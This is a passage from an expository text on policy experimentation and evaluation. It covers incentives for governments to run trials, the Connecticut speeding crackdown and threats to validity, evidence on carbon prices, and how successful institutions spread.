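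For these reasons, Ostrom preferred polycentric governance to full decentralisation. In a polycentric system, many centres of decision at several levels can each make some of their own rules. One of her examples was the Maine lobster fishery. Groups of lobstermen, known as harbour gangs, controlled who could fish from each harbour and where, while the state protected egg-bearing females and set minimum and maximum sizes. In the late 1990s the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water for 6,800 lobstermen and all its other fisheries.

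### Why governments run too few trials

A trial produces a lesson that anyone can use, but whoever runs it pays the whole cost. Suppose a trial of road pricing would cost a state $3 million, and its lesson would be worth $2 million to that state and $2 million to its neighbour. Together the two states would gain $4 million for a cost of $3 million, so somebody should run the trial. But either state on its own would pay $3 million to gain $2 million, so neither runs it. No state would run the trial on its own even if fifty states could each gain $2 million from the lesson, or $100 million in total.

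Even when the lesson from a trial is more valuable, it may be that no state runs the trial. Suppose the lesson is worth 4 to each of two states. A state that runs the trial gains 1, while a state that lets its neighbour run it gains 4. If neither knows what the other will do, one stable outcome is for each to run the trial with probability one quarter, because waiting then brings 4 × ¼ = 1 on average, the same as acting. The chance that nobody runs the trial is ¾ × ¾, or 56 per cent. With ten states, it rises to about 73 per cent, because each state has more neighbours to wait for.

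Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) brought politicians into the problem. According to Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002), voters in her model reward politicians for how well their policies do compared with those of neighbouring governments. A governor whose state is already ahead therefore has little to gain from trying a risky policy. Cai and Treisman add that uncoordinated local governments in her model may also duplicate one another's trials.

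There is some evidence that elections affect how much governments experiment. *The Role of Electoral Incentives for Policy Innovation* (Bernecker, Boyer and Gathmann) studies American governors before and after the welfare reform of 1996. Governors with strong electoral support experimented less than those with little support, and governors who could not stand again experimented more than those seeking re-election. Both findings fit the idea that trials are risky and appeal most to politicians with little to lose.

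A national government can consider the benefits to every state, but its politicians also need to win elections. Cai and Treisman modelled a country of three districts in which a candidate needs the votes of only two. The candidate can offer those two districts safe policies and run risky trials in the third. They conclude that local governments usually run too few trials and central governments usually run too many, often in the wrong places. Even when every district should try a risky but promising policy, a central candidate may avoid trials in the districts that provide the majority.

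Strumpf reached a more mixed conclusion because he assumed that a central government must apply the same policy everywhere. In his model, centralisation leads to more trials when local governments are similar or numerous, since each then has more reason to wait for the others. Decentralisation may lead to more trials when there are several new policies, because a government learns more by trying a policy its neighbour is not trying.

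### Which trials governments choose

Governments that expect others to copy them may also choose the wrong kind of trial. *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, a working paper by Callander and Harstad (2013; final version 2015), models two states whose voters want different versions of a policy, such as a health reform that relies more or less on markets. Each version is a point on a line. Each state picks a version, then decides whether to pay for a trial of it. After seeing both results, it adopts either its own version or its neighbour's. A successful trial adds 1 to a version's value, and a state loses d² if it adopts a version at distance d from its voters' ideal.

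In their numerical example, a trial costs 0.25 and succeeds one time in three. If a state's neighbour is already running a trial, the state gains 1 from running its own when its trial succeeds and the neighbour's fails. This happens with probability ⅓ × ⅔, so it adds 0.22 on average. If both succeed, the state gains only the difference between having its own version and having its neighbour's. If the two versions were identical, this difference would be zero, and the trial would cost 0.25 for an average gain of 0.22, so the state would do better to wait and copy.

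Its neighbour can prevent this by picking a version that the state would dislike copying. Suppose the two states' ideal versions are 0.3 apart. Callander and Harstad's formulas imply that the states would do best together by trying versions about 0.17 apart, because each could then copy the other's version with little loss if it succeeded. Left to themselves, they try versions about 0.83 apart. Each state deliberately tests a version its own voters do not quite want, and the average net benefit to a state falls from 0.29 to 0.18.

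Callander and Harstad then added a national government that cannot direct the trials but later makes both states adopt one version. Requiring a single version is wasteful once the results are in, because a state may have to give up a successful version of its own. But it also gives each state more reason to run a trial beforehand, because a state with no success to offer may have to adopt its neighbour's version even if that failed too. In the example, the versions move to about 0.56 apart and the average net benefit rises to 0.21.

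This works only if trials are more likely to fail than to succeed and the states are fairly similar, with ideals less than 0.35 apart in the example. In an article for Stanford's business school (Andrews, 2015), Callander presented the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform that drew on an earlier Massachusetts system, as the biggest recent example of the process. The model supports this less strongly than he implied. With more than two states, leaving them alone is always better than imposing the winner once the number of states reaches 1/p, where p is the chance that a trial succeeds. If one trial in three succeeds, three states are enough. With fifty states, imposing the winner could help only if fewer than one trial in fifty succeeded.

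A national government would do better to pay for trials. Callander and Harstad show that decentralised states can reach the best joint outcome if those that copy a policy have to pay the state that developed it. A grant can have a similar effect. If a national government paid half the cost of the road-pricing trial, a state would pay 1.5 for a lesson worth 2 to it and would go ahead, though it might still hope that its neighbour would go first.

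### Many small trials or a few large ones

A government with a fixed number of households available for trials can test one idea on all of them or several ideas on smaller groups. Statisticians usually recommend large trials because they give more reliable answers, but *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018, a draft of an article published in 2020) showed that the choice depends on whether most of the gains come from ordinary ideas or from rare, very large successes.

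Suppose a country can enrol 10,000 homes in trials of insulation schemes. A trial on all 10,000 measures a scheme's effect with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.5. If the country instead tests ten schemes on 1,000 homes each, the standard error of each trial is √10 times larger, about 4.7. The government adopts a scheme if the trial result leads it to expect a gain.

If three schemes in ten bring a gain of 1 and the rest a loss of 1, one large trial yields an average gain of 0.086, compared with 0.016 for ten small trials together. A small trial rarely gives good reason to adopt a scheme because its error of 4.7 is much larger than the true effect of 1.

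Now suppose one scheme in fifty brings a gain of 40 and the rest each bring a loss of 1. Even a small trial will almost certainly detect an effect of 40. Ten small trials yield 8 on average, compared with 0.8 for one large trial, because the government tests ten times as many schemes.

The second case is a crude version of a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Azevedo and colleagues proved that running many small trials is best if the tail is fat enough, which roughly means that the third moment, the average of the cubed effect sizes, is not finite. In about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, they found a tail much fatter than this threshold requires. They estimated that Bing was running trials that were too large and testing too few ideas.

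Running many small trials can also be better when effects do not have fat tails. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) modelled effects with an ordinary bell curve and still found that Netflix should test many more ideas. Netflix had so many viewers available that testing an idea on a small share of them gave a useful answer. Likewise, if the large insulation trial's standard error were 0.5 instead of 1.5, ten small trials would yield 0.78 and the large one 0.28, even though no scheme was better than 1.

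Sudijono and colleagues note that the picture is less clear when running a test costs money. This matters for institutions because changing a web page for some users costs very little, but a city that tries a congestion charge has to pass rules, install cameras and persuade drivers. Azevedo and colleagues also assume that the gains from different innovations add up, but the gains from two subsidies for the same boiler may not. Their result applies best to cheap, separable measures such as the wording of an energy bill. A government testing a carbon price has little choice about sample size, since only so many jurisdictions could adopt one.

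### Counting climate experiments

Political scientists and geographers began to count climate experiments when international negotiations were moving slowly. Matthew Hoffmann's *Climate Governance at the Crossroads* (2011) covers 58 initiatives that made rules about climate change across jurisdictions and independently of the United Nations treaty process. Harriet Bulkeley and Vanesa Castán Broto collected 627 experiments in 100 large cities for *Government by experiment?* (2013). They counted a project if people were trying something new in that city to cut emissions or prepare for a changing climate.

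Hildén, Jordan and Huitema (2017), in *The search for climate change and sustainability solutions*, mention more than 5,500 actions inspired by the Covenant of Mayors, a European initiative whose member towns pledge to cut emissions. The figures 58, 627 and 5,500 each count something different, so together they don't show rapid growth. Hildén and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed definition of an experiment, except that it departs from normal practice.

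By that definition, a town that opens its first car-sharing club is experimenting even if nobody checks whether people drive less. Hildén and colleagues report that researchers had published few evaluations of such projects and had mostly described single cases over short periods. The counts therefore measure how many new things people tried, but not how many could have produced evidence of whether they worked.

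In some cities, officials may not intend the experiments to lead to a decision. Bulkeley (2023), in *The condition of urban climate experimentation*, discusses the view that cities are now in a state of permanent experimentation, in which they govern through a stream of pilots and demonstration projects. She notes that many of these projects, such as eco-homes and car-sharing clubs, try things whose possibilities are already fairly well known. Such projects may still be worthwhile because they cut emissions or win support, but they give a society few new options to choose from.

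Whoever designs the pilots also decides which variants exist. *Experimentation* (2018), a chapter in the book *Governing Climate Change*, criticises writers on polycentric governance for neglecting this, using the Clean Development Mechanism as an example. The mechanism allowed rich countries to meet part of their climate commitments by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. The idea was controversial in the late 1980s, when governments disagreed about whether it should serve justice between North and South, technology transfer or cheap emission cuts.

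Supporters of the scheme, including Norway, the Netherlands and the World Bank, started testing it while it was still being debated. Electricity companies paid for tree planting in Guatemala, and later projects improved energy efficiency in Mexico. Those in charge mainly worked out how to measure the emissions saved per dollar and how to divide the credit between investor and host. When governments adopted rules for the mechanism in 2001, they had a decade of experience with a version that suited private investors. The pilots had shown that this version could work, but not that it was better than the alternatives, which nobody had tried.

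### Pilots inside legal limits

Sometimes a law forbids what people want to test, so a trial can start only if a government makes an exception. Utah made one when it allowed a company's AI system to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines that treat chronic conditions.

Suppose a state wanted to go further and let an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It could allow the system to choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which would restrict how much harm a mistake could do. It could also loosen human oversight in stages, for example:

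- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the system has made it.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The size of each stage determines what it can reveal. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake in one prescription out of 200, and the physician notices every mistake. The chance of seeing no mistake among the first 100 patients is about 61 per cent, so a clean first stage would be weak evidence of safety. The chance of seeing none among the first 500 is about 8 per cent. A mistake that occurs once in 5,000 prescriptions would probably not appear in either stage, and might not turn up in the weekly samples for years.

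The stages are better suited to finding the system's errors than to comparing it with a doctor's visit. A physician's corrections can show how often the system makes errors, but for a comparison the state would need similar records for patients who saw a doctor. The thresholds are based on the number of patients rather than on results, so good results alone do not bring the next stage forward, and someone in authority has to be willing to stop the schedule after bad ones.

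## Judging whether a trial worked

Governor Ribicoff said that his crackdown on speeding had saved 40 lives in Connecticut in 1956. He was assuming that without it 324 people would have died on the state's roads, the same number as in 1955. Figures for other years and for neighbouring states suggest that deaths would have fallen somewhat anyway.

### The Connecticut crackdown

Ribicoff announced the crackdown on 23 December 1955. The state would suspend a speeding driver's licence for 30 days after a first conviction, 60 days after a second and indefinitely after a third. Ribicoff appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint lenient ones. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) reports that the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding in the first half of 1956, compared with 231 in the first half of 1955, so the policy was clearly in force.

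Campbell and Ross plotted deaths for every year from 1951 to 1959. The fall in 1956 was the largest in the series, but only slightly larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958, and less than half the size of the rise in 1955. Deaths in Connecticut often changed by that much without a crackdown, so a fall of 40 in one year is weak evidence that the crackdown worked. The longer series also gives Ribicoff some support, because deaths had fallen one year and risen the next before the crackdown, but did not rise in any year after it up to 1959.

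A fall in 1956 was likely anyway because of regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary measurement to follow an extreme one. Suppose a state's roads are equally dangerous every year, and deaths average 290 but vary by chance, typically by about 17. At least 320 people will die in about one year out of 25. If a governor cracks down on speeding only after such a year, deaths will fall the next year by more than 35 on average, even if the crackdown does nothing.

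Ribicoff acted after the worst year of the decade, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Campbell thought the series was too short to tell how much. He advised officials who want an honest answer to work on chronic problems, or to wait a year or two after a bad year before starting. He added that an official who needs a good result should pick the worst year and the worst place.

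Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts, using deaths per 100,000 people. The rate fell in all five states in 1956, and it fell more in Rhode Island, which had no crackdown, than in Connecticut. But over the next three years the rate rose steadily in Rhode Island and fell steadily in Connecticut, and the gap between Connecticut and the four other states widened. Regression to the mean explains why deaths fall after a record year, but it does not plausibly explain why this gap kept growing.

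Campbell and Ross found "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused the reduction. A year later, Campbell was willing to conclude that it had some effect, mainly because of the figures for 1957 to 1959. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not vindicate Ribicoff, who declared success at the end of 1956, before the best evidence for his policy existed.

Neighbouring states make useful comparisons because they share Connecticut's weather and car models. But people drive across state lines, so the crackdown may also have slowed drivers in Massachusetts, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. Using a distant place avoids this problem. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes research on new driving laws in Arizona and San Diego that used El Paso, Texas, for comparison. El Paso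 had not changed its laws, and its death rate showed no similar change in 1982.

### Threats to validity

Campbell called rival explanations for a result "threats to validity." He listed nine that can mislead people about whether a policy had an effect where it was tried.

| Threat | Rival explanation | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| History | Something else happened at the same time | 1956 was a dry year, so fewer cars skidded |
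| Maturation | A trend was already under way | Roads and medical care were improving every year |
| Instability | The figure varies by chance | A small town has three road deaths one year and none the next |
| Testing | Measuring or publishing the figure changed behaviour | Newspapers reported the 1955 record and drivers slowed down |
| Instrumentation | Officials changed how they count | A new police chief records thefts that earlier chiefs ignored |
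| Regression | The trial began after an extreme value | Ribicoff acted after a record year |
| Selection | The groups differed from the start | Households that apply for a heat-pump subsidy already cared about their gas use |
| Mortality | More people dropped out of one group than the other | Households without the subsidy stop answering the survey |
| Selection and maturation together | The groups were changing at different speeds | Districts with the subsidy were already cutting gas use faster |

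These threats can hide a real success as well as create a false one. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty thefts rose sharply, while reported murders hardly changed. His reforms included better record-keeping, so officers began to record complaints that they had previously left out.

A significance test can rule out only one rival explanation, instability, which is chance variation in the figures. Suppose that 1956 was an unusually dry year, and that the weather prevented 40 deaths and the crackdown prevented none. If deaths normally varied very little, the fall would be statistically significant, and an analyst would be right to say that it was not due to chance but wrong to say that the crackdown caused it. More precise figures would not help, because they would make the analyst more certain that deaths had fallen without showing why.

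In *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown*, the psychologist Gene Glass compared death rates in the 60 months before the crackdown with those in the 48 months after it. He first removed the seasonal pattern, because deaths per mile usually fell from December to January, and this drop would otherwise have looked like an effect of a policy that began at the new year. The result for Connecticut alone was inconclusive. Compared with its four neighbours, Connecticut's death rate had shifted downwards by an extra 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, a difference that would arise by chance 6.5 per cent of the time. Campbell's 1969 paper describes a significant fall in Connecticut's own series, which Glass did not find. Glass also warned that he had not corrected for regression to the mean.

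Campbell thought a rival explanation had to be plausible in the particular case to justify dismissing a result, because a critic can always invent a possible one. He also thought someone should check it. For example, a critic who suspects the weather or seat belts can look up how much it rained in Connecticut in 1956 or how many people bought seat belts.

### Randomisation, comparison series and synthetic controls

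If a government chooses 100 of its 200 districts by lottery to receive the heat-pump subsidy, districts with mild winters, keen mayors or falling gas use will be divided about evenly between the two groups. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, which is what a significance test measures. Randomisation therefore deals with history, maturation, regression and selection together, as well as rival explanations that nobody has thought of.

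Random assignment does not solve every problem that arises later in a trial. *Social Experimentation and Social Reform* (1992), a review of American social experiments, describes several. Many people dropped out, especially from control groups. Staff who found better ways to run a programme changed it halfway through, so the researchers were no longer testing one programme. Some trials had such serious problems that researchers had to treat them as quasi-experiments, which estimate a policy's effect without random assignment.

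Campbell argued that a lottery is also the fairest way to share out something scarce. In the trials of the Salk polio vaccine, there was not enough vaccine for every child, so most would have gone without it anyway. A government that insists on helping the neediest first can still learn something about the effect of its help by using a strict cut-off. Suppose it gives insulation grants to every home that scores below 40 on an energy rating. Homes that score 39 and 41 are nearly identical except for the grant, so a sudden jump in heating bills at 40 shows what the grant did. This design, known as regression discontinuity, measures the effect only for homes near the cut-off.

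A government that applies a policy to a whole country at once cannot choose by lottery who gets it, but an evaluator can still compare the results with a series from places without the policy, as Campbell and Ross did. The simplest way to do this is called difference-in-differences. If the death rate fell by 3 in a state with a crackdown and by 1 in its neighbours, the estimated effect is a fall of 2. This removes the effect of whatever the states have in common, such as the weather and safer cars, but it assumes that their rates would have moved in parallel without the policy. A long series from before the policy lets people check whether the rates moved in parallel then.

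A synthetic control is useful when no single place moved in parallel with the one that adopted the policy. The evaluator builds a weighted average of several places that tracks it closely in the years before. Suppose a country is about to introduce a carbon price:

| Emissions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 (after the price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the price | 100 | 96 | 92 | 80 |
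| Country A | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| Country B | 100 | 94 | 88 | 82 |
| Average of A and B | 100 | 96 | 92 | 88 |

The price seems to have cut emissions by 14 points compared with country A, but by only 2 compared with country B. The average of A and B matched the country's emissions exactly before the price, so the estimate of 8 points from that average is more credible than either of the others. It would still be wrong if something else that affected emissions, such as the closure of a steelworks, happened in the country in year 4.

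Such comparisons are possible only where some places have the policy and others do not. Campbell pointed out that he and Ross could study the crackdown only because traffic law differed between the states. He recommended that central governments vary how they introduce a reform to create comparison groups.

### When people change the number and not the problem

All these designs assume the figures are accurate. Campbell later warned that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to measure. *Social Experimentation and Social Reform* quotes the warning and describes staff who pursued the researchers' chosen indicators rather than the programme's goals.

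In Texarkana, on the border between Texas and Arkansas, schools paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils answers to questions that would be on the final test. The scores were then a poor measure of how much the pupils had learned, and the pupils had spent lessons memorising answers. Police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve, let burglars earn lighter sentences by confessing to other burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. The clearance rate rose, and the burglars who confessed to the most crimes received the least punishment.

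The same thing could happen with climate policy. If a ministry pays councils for each heat pump they install, some councils will install them in homes that keep using gas boilers. Gas bills would be a better measure, because a household has no reason to pay for gas it does not use. Under a carbon price, companies pay for each tonne of emissions they report, so they have a reason to underreport unless somebody independent checks.

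Campbell's remedy was to use several imperfect measures, let the political opposition add its own, and keep the records public and open to audit by both parties. In Connecticut, Campbell and Ross looked at more than deaths and found side effects of the crackdown. Almost no licence suspensions were for driving while already suspended before the crackdown, but about 4 to 6 per cent were afterwards. Courts also seemed to find more speeding drivers not guilty, perhaps because the punishment had become so harsh.

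### How much carbon prices cut emissions

Most evaluations of climate policy compare places that have a policy with places that don't. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes. On average, emissions were 10.4 per cent lower than they would have been without the carbon price. The reduction was 13.1 per cent for China's pilot trading schemes, 7.3 per cent for the European Union's scheme and 5.4 per cent for British Columbia's tax.

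They judged 46 per cent of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias, often because the comparison group was unsuitable or the researchers had not allowed for other policies. The average hardly changed when they left these studies out. The bigger problem was that only about 30 per cent of the estimates had adequate statistical power.

Low power exaggerates published effects when journals prefer significant results. Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions by 5 per cent, and each study has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An estimate is significant only if it shows a cut of about 10 per cent or more, so if journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be at least about twice the true effect. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found signs of this publication bias. When they used only the estimates with adequate power, the average cut was 6.8 per cent,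 which is a better guide than the uncorrected average of 10.4 per cent.

The results are less useful for deciding how high a carbon price should be. The Chinese pilots had average prices below $8 a tonne and larger emissions cuts than the European scheme, whose price averaged $20. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues suggest that cutting emissions was cheaper in China and that fewer other policies were already reducing them. Since 91 per cent of the variation in prices was between schemes, they could not separate the effect of the price from other differences between the places. The few studies of price rises within a scheme suggest that higher prices cut emissions further.

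The scheme with the largest estimated cut, 21 per cent, illustrates the threat from history. Eleven north-eastern American states put a price on power-station emissions that averaged only $3. At about the same time, the shale boom made natural gas much cheaper, which gave power companies a reason to switch from coal to gas whatever the carbon price. Other states had cheap gas too, so comparing the north-east with them removes much of the effect of cheap gas, unless north-eastern power companies were better placed to switch. The estimate for this scheme was lower after the correction for publication bias.

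Many schemes have never been evaluated. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found no studies of 18 of the 38 carbon prices in force by 2015.

### Searching for large cuts in emissions

A researcher can also start with a sudden fall in emissions and look for the policy that caused it. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues did this for 41 countries in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024). They used a database from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that lists about 1,500 occasions between 1998 and 2022 when a government adopted or tightened a climate policy.

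Stechemesser and colleagues looked for falls in emissions before checking the policy database. For buildings, electricity, industry and transport, they predicted each country's emissions from its population, economic output, weather and existing trend, and from what happened in other countries. An algorithm then searched for breaks, points where emissions fell sharply and stayed below the prediction. It found 69, with an average cut of 19.4 per cent. Synthetic controls gave very similar estimates. The database listed at least one policy within about two years of 63 of the breaks.

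More than 63 of the 1,500 policies may have worked, because the method could not detect cuts smaller than 4.5 to 13 per cent, depending on the case. It would often miss a carbon price with the average effect of 6.8 per cent. It also misses gradual change. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Robin Lamboll of Imperial College London said that most climate policies work slowly, by making new equipment more efficient. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics gave the example of Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which created five-year limits on emissions but no sudden break. According to INET Oxford's *Our Climate Policy Explorer shows which climate policies have succeeded*, the search found large breaks in Britain only in the electricity sector. British policies on heating and transport may have done little or worked too gradually for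 the method to detect.

The match in timing is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 25 years, 41 countries and four sectors, each sector of each country would have about nine, or one every two or three years. If governments had adopted them at random times, a window of two years on either side of any date would contain at least one policy about 84 per cent of the time. The actual share was 91 per cent, or 63 of the 69 breaks. This calculation is rough, because governments tend to adopt policies in bunches, but it suggests that the breaks are better evidence that emissions fell sharply than of which policies caused the fall.

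### Policies that may work only together

Stechemesser and colleagues matched 70 per cent of the breaks to two or more policies, and most types of policy had larger effects in combination. In buildings, for example, bans and phase-outs of fossil-fuel heating coincided with emissions cuts of about 32 per cent when combined with other policies and about 13 per cent alone. Taxes were the exception, with similar or larger effects alone. OECD's *What works groundbreaking evaluation on the effectiveness of climate policies* (2025) states without qualification that mixes are more effective than single policies, but Stechemesser and colleagues called their comparison "suggestive evidence".

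To find out whether two policies reinforce each other, an evaluator needs to compare places with neither policy, places with each policy alone and places with both. Suppose a subsidy alone cuts emissions by 3 per cent, a tax alone by 5 per cent, and the two together by 12 per cent. The combined cut is 4 percentage points larger than the two separate cuts added together. If every country with either policy has both, the evaluator can observe only the 12 per cent cut and can't tell whether the tax caused all of it.

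Britain's electricity sector is close to this situation. Its emissions dropped abruptly in 2015 and 2016, after the government introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013. Earlier studies attributed most of the drop to the carbon price. But around the same time, the government was also supporting renewable power, tightening limits on air pollution and announcing that coal power would end.

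The comparison also leaves out failures, because Stechemesser and colleagues averaged the effects only of mixes that coincided with a large fall in emissions. Their figures measure how big the successes were, but not how likely a government is to succeed if it adopts the same mix. They warn against reading the figures as the average effect of a type of policy.

Some of their comparisons rest on very few cases. They found no successful carbon price in the electricity sector of developing countries, and the OECD says prices there were partly too low. But the percentages they report imply only three successes of any kind in that group, and about 13 per cent of the policies there were pricing measures. If pricing worked as often as everything else, and each success had a single cause, there would still be a 66 per cent chance that none of the three was a pricing measure.

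### A randomised trial of adaptation workshops

Governments can rarely assign carbon prices at random, but they can randomize smaller measures, such as helping communities adapt to a changing climate. For *The impacts of a capacity-building workshop in a randomized adaptation project*, Alpízar, Bernedo Del Carpio and colleagues (2019) worked with the councils that manage more than 200 community water systems in a dry part of Central America. They randomly chose which councils would receive a one-day workshop on local climate projections and the practices that experts recommended. The workshop drew on more than three years of research, but two years later the researchers detected no difference between the two groups in how the councils priced or managed their water.

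The trial depended on people willing to learn that the workshop had failed. As Ferraro, one of the researchers, recounts in *Test and Adapt*, the Canadian agency that paid for the project first objected that it would be wrong to deny poor communities a workshop. He replied that nobody knew whether the workshop was a good thing, and that it took up participants' time and might give them bad advice. The agency agreed, but the project's money would run out before anyone could measure the results. Ferraro could not find a funder for the $15,000 follow-up, so he paid for it from his own research funds.

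The team also had different people design the workshop, collect the data and analyse it, so that nobody with a stake in the workshop could find an effect that was not there.

Failing to detect a difference does not prove that the workshop had no effect. If 100 councils attended and 100 did not, and half of them would have adopted a certain practice without it, the true difference would have to be at least about 20 percentage points for a simple comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. It also measured what the councils did, not whether their communities had more water in the next drought.

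### From emissions to the climate

None of these studies measured a policy's effect on the climate. Carbon dioxide from every country mixes in one atmosphere, so there is no untreated planet for comparison, and a single country's contribution is too small to detect. Climate scientists estimate that every thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly half a degree Celsius. Stechemesser and colleagues estimated that the successful policies they found across all the countries prevented between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions. This would reduce warming by less than a thousandth of a degree, while the global average temperature varies naturally by about a hundred times as much from one year to the next.

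A government that wants to know how much a policy affected the climate has to work it out in two steps. It can compare places to estimate how much the policy cut emissions, then use climate physics to calculate how much warming the avoided emissions would have caused. Any error in the first step carries over into the second. If a carbon price moved some factories abroad, for instance, domestic emissions would fall by more than global emissions, and a calculation based on domestic emissions would overstate the benefit to the climate.

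## How institutions that work are copied

When a policy works in one place, other places can adopt it without repeating the search that produced it. Political scientists call the spread of policies between jurisdictions policy diffusion. A whole society can benefit from one local success this way, but failed policies can spread too, and successful ones often stay where they began.

### Four reasons to adopt a neighbour's policy

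Suppose one region gives a tax credit to companies that make heat pumps, and a few years later a second region does the same. Its officials could have had any of four reasons:

- Learning: they looked at what the credit had achieved and thought the results were good.
- Competition: they feared that manufacturers would move to the first region.
- Imitation: they admired the first region's government or belonged to the same party.
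- Coercion: the national government threatened to withhold money from regions without a credit.

States may imitate others run by the same party. For example, *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) notes that Republican-controlled states may copy one another's voter identification laws and abortion bans, regardless of what those laws have achieved elsewhere. Coercion can spread institutions that harm the people who live under them. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni and colleagues, 2021) describes how Spanish and Portuguese conquerors set up institutions in Latin America to extract wealth for their home countries, and how these institutions held back the region's economies long afterwards.

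Only officials who are learning would change their minds if the tax credit had failed. Officials who are competing care whether the credit attracts factories, but not whether the country gains from it. If both regions offer it, the factories may end up where they would have gone anyway, and taxpayers in both regions will have paid for it.

Learning is therefore the only one of the four that resembles replication in science, and only partly, since governments rarely adopt a policy to check the first result. If thirty states adopt a policy after one state's successful trial, and none of the thirty measures what happens, the policy has still been tested only once.

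### How copying success spreads an institution

Suppose ten of 100 towns have a rule for sharing irrigation water that works better than the rule in the other 90. Every year, each town compares its harvest with that of another town picked at random. If the other town did better, it adopts that town's rule half of the time. In the first year, about nine of the 90 towns compare themselves with one of the ten successful towns, and four or five of them switch. If x is the share of towns with the better rule, it grows each year by

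½ × x × (1 − x).

The rule spreads slowly at first, because there are few successes to copy, and slowly at the end, because few towns are left to switch. About half of the towns have it after five years and 95 per cent after ten.

The better rule spreads much more slowly when results are noisy. If the weather affects harvests so much that the worse rule looks better in 40 per cent of comparisons, some towns switch to it, and the ½ in the formula falls to ⅒. After ten years, only 23 per cent of towns have the better rule.

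What spreads also depends on whom people copy. Currie and colleagues point out that people who copy whoever is doing best may copy free-riders, who benefit from other people's work without contributing. When a village maintains a canal together, a farmer who stays at home gets the same water and more free time. If the neighbours copy him, the canal silts up. Similarly, a country that does nothing about its emissions benefits from other countries' cuts without paying for its own, so governments that copy whichever economy did best last year may copy inaction.

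An institution can change which behaviour benefits an individual most. Some irrigation communities in Nepal put a rule-breaker's cow in a pen in the middle of the village, where everyone recognises it and anyone may milk it until the owner pays a fine. Free-riding then leaves people worse off, so those who copy successful neighbours copy the ones who follow the rules.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under such rules. In each of 30 rounds, participants joined one of two groups and decided how much of their money to put into a common pool, which the experimenters increased and shared equally among the group. Members of one group could then pay to reduce or raise one another's earnings, while members of the other could not.

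Suppose a group has ten members with 20 tokens each, and every token put into a shared pool becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally among the members. If everyone contributes everything, each member ends up with 32 tokens. But a member gets back only 0.16 tokens for each token they contribute, so they earn more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

After each round, participants saw what people in both groups had earned. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end more than nine in ten were in it and contributing nearly everything, while contributions in the other group collapsed.

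The experiment shows that people can come to choose an institution they initially avoid if its success is easy to see. However, participants had accurate results within minutes and could move freely between groups. Each group also kept its own pool, so people who stayed in the group without sanctions lost the benefit of others' contributions. A country that refuses to join an emissions agreement still benefits from other countries' cuts because they share the atmosphere, so it has less reason to join.

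### Selection and drift in online communities

Institutions can also become more or less common for reasons unrelated to success. Zhong, Frey and Hilbert (2022), in *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, tried to separate these changes from those driven by success in nearly 15,000 online communities between 2014 and 2016. Each community was a server for Minecraft, a game in which players build things and gather resources together. Server administrators can install small programs called plugins that enforce rules, for example by protecting players' property.

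Zhong and colleagues used the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. It divides the change in the average share of some type of rule into two parts:

change in average share = covariance of relative growth and share + average change within communities.

The covariance measures whether communities with more of that type of rule grew faster than others. Suppose two servers have 100 players each, and administrative rules, which strengthen the administrators' control, make up 60 per cent of the rules on one and 20 per cent on the other. The average across players is 40 per cent. The next month, the first server has 150 players and the second has 50, so the average rises to 50 per cent even though neither server changed its rules. This 10-point rise is selection. If the administrators also cut the share of administrative rules on both servers by four points, the average ends up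 at 46 per cent, and the other part measures this four-point fall within servers.

Zhong and colleagues found that selection favoured administrative rules and rules for passing information from administrators to players, but that other forces reduced the share of administrative rules. They found no significant effect of selection or of other forces on rules about communication between players or about property and trade.

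The covariance does not show whether administrative rules help a server grow or a growing server needs more of them. The second part of the equation is a remainder, so it includes blind copying, random changes and administrators' deliberate choices. Zhong and colleagues left out about 70,000 servers that survived for less than a month, and these would have been useful evidence about which rules fail.

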